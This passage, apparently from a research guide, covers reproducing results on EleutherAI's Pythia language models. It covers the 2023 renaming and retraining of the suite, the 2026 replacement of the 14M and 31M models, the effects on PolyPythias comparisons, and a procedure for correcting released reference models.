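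2. **Check the hashes** of the weights, tokenizer and prompt file.
3. **Compare the tokens for a few prompts.** Make sure that the position labelled "false answer" really contains it. An extra start token would put it one place off.
4. **Run the unchanged model on about 20 prompts.** Compare log-probabilities first, because centring the output matrix changes logits but not probabilities. Choose a tolerance for rounding beforehand.
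5. **Compare internal values.** If the log-probabilities match but the logits don't, the two laboratories have probably processed the weights differently. If the three heads' attention weights differ too, check the layer numbers and token positions.
6. **Try the intervention on one prompt.** A multiplier of 1 should reproduce the unchanged result. Then compare the saved logits with a multiplier of 5.
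7. **Run all the prompts and controls.** Compare the answers prompt by prompt, not just the totals.
8. **Change the prompts or the model.** Do this only after the original result matches, and change one thing at a time. Otherwise, a failure could come from either the new conditions or a mistake in repeating the old ones.

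## Correcting a reference model after release

A laboratory can follow every step of a published record and still get a different result if the developer has since replaced the model. EleutherAI replaced one Pythia model in January 2023, the whole suite that spring, and two of the smallest models in February 2026.

### New names in January 2023

On 20 January 2023, EleutherAI renamed all the Pythia models, so 19M became 70M and 13B became 12B. The new names give the total parameter count, including embeddings, as with GPT-2, BLOOM and OPT, and are a better guide to how much memory a model needs. The old names mixed two systems. Judging by the parameter counts on the model cards, 19M and 800M excluded embeddings, while 125M, 1.3B and 6.7B were the names of OPT models with the same layout.

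The renaming did little harm. No old name became the new name of a different model, so "Pythia-2.7B" can mean only one size. The same changelog entry, in the README copied by Ecosyste.ms, records a more serious correction. Because of a typo, one model was smaller than EleutherAI had thought, so EleutherAI replaced it with one of the intended size. The entry doesn't name the model, but it links to the card for the deduplicated 410M model, which may be the one replaced. Anyone with a copy from before the entry's date would have to count its parameters and compare the total with the table below.

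### Retraining the whole suite

EleutherAI calls the original suite v0 and the retrained one v1. The table shows how v0's settings varied with model size. For v1, EleutherAI trained every model for 143,000 updates with batches of about 2 million tokens, and lowered the learning rate to 10% of its peak by the end of training.

| Name before 2023 | Current name | Total parameters | v0 batch, in tokens | v0 updates | v0 final learning rate |
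|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19M | 70M | 70,426,624 | 2 million | 143,000 | 10% of peak |
| 125M | 160M | 162,322,944 | 4 million | 71,500 | 10% of peak |
| 350M | 410M | 405,334,016 | 4 million | 71,500 | 10% of peak |
| 800M | 1B | 1,011,781,632 | 2 million | 143,000 | 10% of peak |
| 1.3B | 1.4B | 1,414,647,808 | 4 million | 71,500 | 10% of peak |
| 2.7B | 2.8B | 2,775,208,960 | 2 million | 143,000 | 10% of peak |
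| 6.7B | 6.9B | 6,857,302,016 | 2 million | 143,000 | 0 |
| 13B | 12B | 11,846,072,320 | 2 million | 143,000 | 0 |

EleutherAI also added the checkpoints from step 0 to step 512, which v0 lacks, and trained v1 with Flash Attention, a faster way of computing attention.

The final learning rate matters for experiments on late training. On a cosine schedule, the 6.9B model's learning rate at step 133,000 would be about 1% of its peak in v0 and 11% in v1. Biderman and colleagues restarted that model at about that step for their pronoun experiment. If the v0 model were restarted there on its original schedule, its average learning rate on the altered text would be about 25 times lower than v1's.

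According to *Pythia*, the team didn't expect the changes to affect its findings significantly, and reran every analysis on v1 to confirm this. The paper reports only the v1 results, so readers can't see how closely they matched the original ones. Publishing both would have been useful, especially for the pronoun experiment.

EleutherAI also found that retraining had no effect on benchmark performance, but the weights changed a great deal. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* compared the v0 standard 2.8B model with the v1 model labelled "2.8b-deduped", which probably trained on the standard Pile too. At this size, both versions used the same batch size and learning-rate floor. Their weights had a cosine similarity of 0.994 at step 1,000 but only 0.46 at the end of training, close to the final 0.43 between the v0 standard and deduplicated models. The author calls this a very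 noisy signal, but it is reason enough not to assume that a head number or an SAE carries over from v0 to v1.

The paper gives a total of 544,280 A100-hours for training two versions of the suite twice, which implies 272,140 for the retraining, or about $800,000 at roughly $3 an hour. The total is four times the figure for one v1 suite, but the v0 runs lacked Flash Attention and must have been slower, so the true total was probably higher and the retraining's share somewhat less than half.

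#### The changeover

According to the paper, v0 was overwritten on 31 March 2023. But the README gives 3 April as the date of the new release, and the commit histories of EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023) and *pythia-1.4b-deduped* (2023) show that the new files were uploaded that day. A model downloaded between those dates could be either version.

The documentation took longer to correct. In its first card for the v1 1B model, EleutherAI listed the changes from v0 and advised newcomers to use the retrained suite. But the card's table still gave a batch size of 4 million tokens for three of the models, which contradicted the text further down. EleutherAI corrected the batch sizes on at least two of the cards on 8 June, more than two months after the release.

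The paper also promised semantic versioning for any further fixes, which gives each version three numbers, such as 2.1.3. The first changes when an update could break existing work, the second when the developer adds something, and the third for small repairs. The developers seem to have made little use of this scheme. Ecosyste.ms listed no version tags for the suite's GitHub repository, and the next replacement weights came without a version number.

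### The 14M and 31M models

EleutherAI announced two smaller models, 14M and 31M, in November 2023 because some researchers had asked for them. It had released the deduplicated versions under the standard names. The README listed both as standard models and mentioned plans to train deduplicated versions later.

Pythia Paths describes this mix-up and its effect on later research, and EleutherAI confirms that it happened. According to a note on the card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M*, the address held a model trained on the deduplicated Pile before 27 February 2026. That model is now at "pythia-14m-deduped", and a model trained on the standard Pile has replaced it. The card for *Pythia-31M* has the same note for that size. In both notes, EleutherAI apologises for the confusion but does not explain how the mistake happened or which results it affects.

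Users had little chance of noticing. A file list from before the swap shows that EleutherAI's *pythia-14m* repository had weights, a configuration and tokenizer files but no README, so it had no model card to identify the dataset. The only description of the dataset was on GitHub, and it was incorrect.

#### The effect on PolyPythias

van der Wal and colleagues trained seeds 1 to 9 on the standard Pile and compared them with the existing default run, which they called seed 0. Pythia Paths used the commit hashes in their archived evaluations to trace the default 14M and 31M runs to the deduplicated repositories. The published comparisons between seed 0 and the other seeds at these two sizes therefore vary the dataset as well as the seed. The comparisons at 70M, 160M and 410M don't have this problem.

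The error is probably modest, though this is a guess because no one has published a corrected comparison. Deduplication made no clear difference to benchmark scores in the original suite, and the v0 comparison at 2.8B suggests that changing the dataset version changes the weights only slightly more than retraining does. Researchers could easily leave out the default run. If an effect appears in every run tested, the upper bound on the share of runs that would lack it rises only from 26% with ten runs to 28% with nine.

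It's still easy to make the same mistake. The PolyPythias collection on Hugging Face lists seeds 1 to 9 beside the deduplicated model for the 14M and 31M sizes, but beside the standard model for the other three sizes. This may be because the collection followed the old repositories when EleutherAI renamed them. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* adds to the confusion, because in mid-2026 it still stated that the model had no standard counterpart. A third party's copy named "pythia-14m" has the same card, and correcting the original repository won't change the copy.

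### Checking a dataset label

Outsiders can test a label like this without the developer's help. The data-order test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* cast doubt on the v1 model labelled "2.8b-deduped". Reassuringly, the test found no link to either Pythia data order in two controls, Llama 3 8B (p = 0.23 and 0.13) and a 6.9B v0 model that EleutherAI had trained with a different seed (p = 0.59 and 0.54).

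The reproduction project then checked the 2.8B model's label by retraining. Its author trained from the step-0 checkpoint on both the standard and the deduplicated Pile, and the standard Pile produced weights closer to EleutherAI's in every comparison. A control run on the deduplicated 70M model gave the opposite result, as expected. After 1,000 steps, the new weights were at a distance of 113 from EleutherAI's with the deduplicated data and 122 with the standard data. The author considers the evidence about the 2.8B model "convincing but not conclusive", which seems fair, since none of the runs matched EleutherAI's weights exactly.

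If the label is wrong, v1 has no deduplicated 2.8B model. Training one would take about 14,240 A100-hours. Until then, a researcher could use "pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0", in which the reproduction project noticed no faults. Its batch size and learning-rate floor match v1's, but it has no checkpoints before step 1,000.

### Finding the version behind an older paper

A full commit hash identifies the model version a paper used, although the commit may have moved to another repository. For example, an old hash missing from "pythia-14m" may be under "pythia-14m-deduped". When a paper gives no hash, other details can narrow down the version.

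| Detail in the paper | Likely version |
|---|---|
| A repository name with an old size, such as "pythia-2.7b" | v0 |
| A repository name ending in "-v0" | v0 |
| A checkpoint from steps 0 to 512 | v1 |
| 71,500 training steps for the 160M, 410M or 1.4B model | v0 |
| A batch of 4 million tokens | Unclear, because early v1 cards repeated the v0 table |
| A download date before 31 March 2023 | v0 |
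| A download date after 3 April 2023, from a repository without "-v0" | v1 |
| "pythia-14m" or "pythia-31m", downloaded before 27 February 2026 | The model trained on deduplicated data |

The download date matters more than the publication date because researchers may run their experiments months before a paper comes out. A paper from the summer of 2023 could easily be about v0. An old size name in the text is weaker evidence than one in a repository name, since EleutherAI warns that some documentation may still use the old names by accident.

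If nobody recorded which version of a model a paper used, the researchers' old download cache may still identify it, because Hugging Face's software normally stores downloaded models in folders named after the commit hash. For the old 14M model, a folder name beginning with f330256 would be one match.

If that fails, a researcher can run one of the paper's results on both versions. EleutherAI's *pythia-12b-deduped-v0* and the other v0 repositories are still online, and the old 2.7B and current "2.8b-v0" repositories hold identical models. If only one version reproduces the published number, the paper probably used that one. If both do, the paper's version remains unknown, but the difference probably doesn't matter for that result.

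The number in a v0 checkpoint label can be twice the real number of updates, so a researcher should compare checkpoints by the amount of training text and work out the learning rate separately.

### When to run a result again

A corrected release doesn't make every earlier result wrong. A finding that a certain head in the old 14M model copies names is still true of those weights. The paper that reported it needs a corrected model name, but researchers need to repeat the work only if they want to make the same claim about the new model.

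Comparisons are more vulnerable to errors in the reference models. The v0 1B model used batches of 2 million tokens and the 1.4B model used batches of 4 million, so a study that found a difference between them should be run again on v1. A v0 study that found that weights settle more at the end of training in the 6.9B model than in the 2.8B model should also be rerun, because the larger model's learning rate fell to zero. A study that matched the old 14M checkpoints to batches from the standard Pile needs repeating most urgently, since the model trained on different batches.

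The table applies this to four studies of small Pythia models. It assumes that they used EleutherAI's public repositories.

| Study | Models it used | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| van der Wal and colleagues | The default 14M and 31M runs, compared with seeds 1 to 9 | Repeat with the current default models, or leave the default runs out |
| Rivière and Trott | The default 14M model, plus a search for similar heads in nine other seeds | Relabel the default model's results, and repeat them before comparing it with the other seeds |
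| Trott | Seeds 1 to 9 at 14M | Nothing |
| Fehlauer and colleagues | Seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | Nothing |

A wrong label can also make a comparison look like a worse test of size than it is. Someone who compared the old 14M model with the deduplicated 70M model, thinking that the datasets differed, was comparing two models trained on deduplicated data.

### A correction procedure

Pythia's history suggests the following procedure for developers who find a mistake in a released model.

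1. Put a dated warning on the model card as soon as the fault is confirmed, even if the replacement isn't ready. People will go on downloading the model in the meantime.
2. Decide whether to correct the weights or the label. Changing a label takes minutes, while a new 12B run takes 72,300 A100-hours. A wrong dataset name usually needs only a new label, unless the suite then lacks a model that people need.
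3. Give the new weights a new name, and never reuse the old one for them.
4. Keep the old files online with their full commit history. The v0 12B deduplicated model was still getting about 560 downloads a month in 2026. Some of those may be automated, but people also need the old files to check old papers.
5. Add an entry to one dated changelog that covers the whole suite, with the old and new hashes. EleutherAI recorded the 2026 swap in a note at the top of each card, but the section headed "Changelog" on the same cards still covers only the change from v0 to v1.
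6. List the kinds of result that the fault affects and the kinds that it doesn't. The developers are in the best position to do this because they know exactly what changed.
7. Notify users. This means writing to the authors of papers known to use the model, posting in its discussion page, and telling the maintainers of software that loads it by name.
8. Issue a new version number and a new DOI. Even a small project can get a DOI, as Dahiya and Blondin did. If they later replaced their weights, a second DOI would let readers tell the two sets apart.

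An entry for the 14M correction could look like this. The developers would add the version numbers and full hashes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 27 February 2026 |
| Repository | EleutherAI/pythia-14m |
| Fault | The README listed the model as standard, but it had trained on the deduplicated Pile |
| Period affected | From the release in 2023 until the date above |
| Old weights | Now at EleutherAI/pythia-14m-deduped, with their original commits |
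| New weights | A model trained on the standard Pile |
| Affected | Comparisons with seeds 1 to 9; comparisons with larger standard models; any work that matched checkpoints to standard batches |
| Not affected | Comparisons among seeds 1 to 9; comparisons with larger deduplicated models |
| Action | Change the model's name in existing papers, and repeat the affected comparisons |

EleutherAI did several of these things well. It kept the old weights when it retrained the suite and when it replaced the 14M and 31M models. It also explained the v1 changes in detail and reran its own analyses. Its main mistake was giving the new models the same names as the old ones.

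### Overwriting or permanent names

The best reason to overwrite a model is that most people load it by name. A student who copies an example from a tutorial will get whatever is at "pythia-1.4b", and probably won't read the changelog. If EleutherAI had released v1 under new names, many newcomers would have kept using the less consistent models for years. Leaving the old 14M model in place would also have kept a misleading name, because in the rest of the suite a name without "deduped" means the model was trained on the standard Pile.

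Permanent names protect people who have already used the model. If a name is reassigned to different weights, every script that relies on it loads the new ones, usually without an error message because they have the same shape. The researcher notices only that an earlier result no longer reproduces. A newcomer who loads an outdated model is better off, because they can still read a warning on its card and their results will match earlier papers about it.

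After the 2026 swap, a script that loads "pythia-14m" at an old commit will probably fail, because the commit now belongs to another repository. The failure is inconvenient, but it alerts the user to the change. A script that specifies only the name will load the new model without an error, so the user may not notice the swap.

Developers can give each version a permanent name, such as "pythia-14m-1.0" and "pythia-14m-2.0", and let a separate name like "pythia-14m-latest" point to the newest. Tutorials could use the moving name, and papers would have to cite a permanent one. Some authors will cite the moving name anyway. Software could help by printing the permanent name and commit whenever it loads a model by the moving name.

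Permanent names seem clearly better for a reference model, since its purpose is to let people compare results from different years. Overwriting is easier to defend in the first few weeks after release, when few people have built on the model. EleutherAI's March 2023 decision was reasonable on those grounds, because v0 was a preliminary release. By February 2026, researchers had been using the small models for more than two years, and a new name such as "pythia-14m-standard" would have avoided using one address for two different models.
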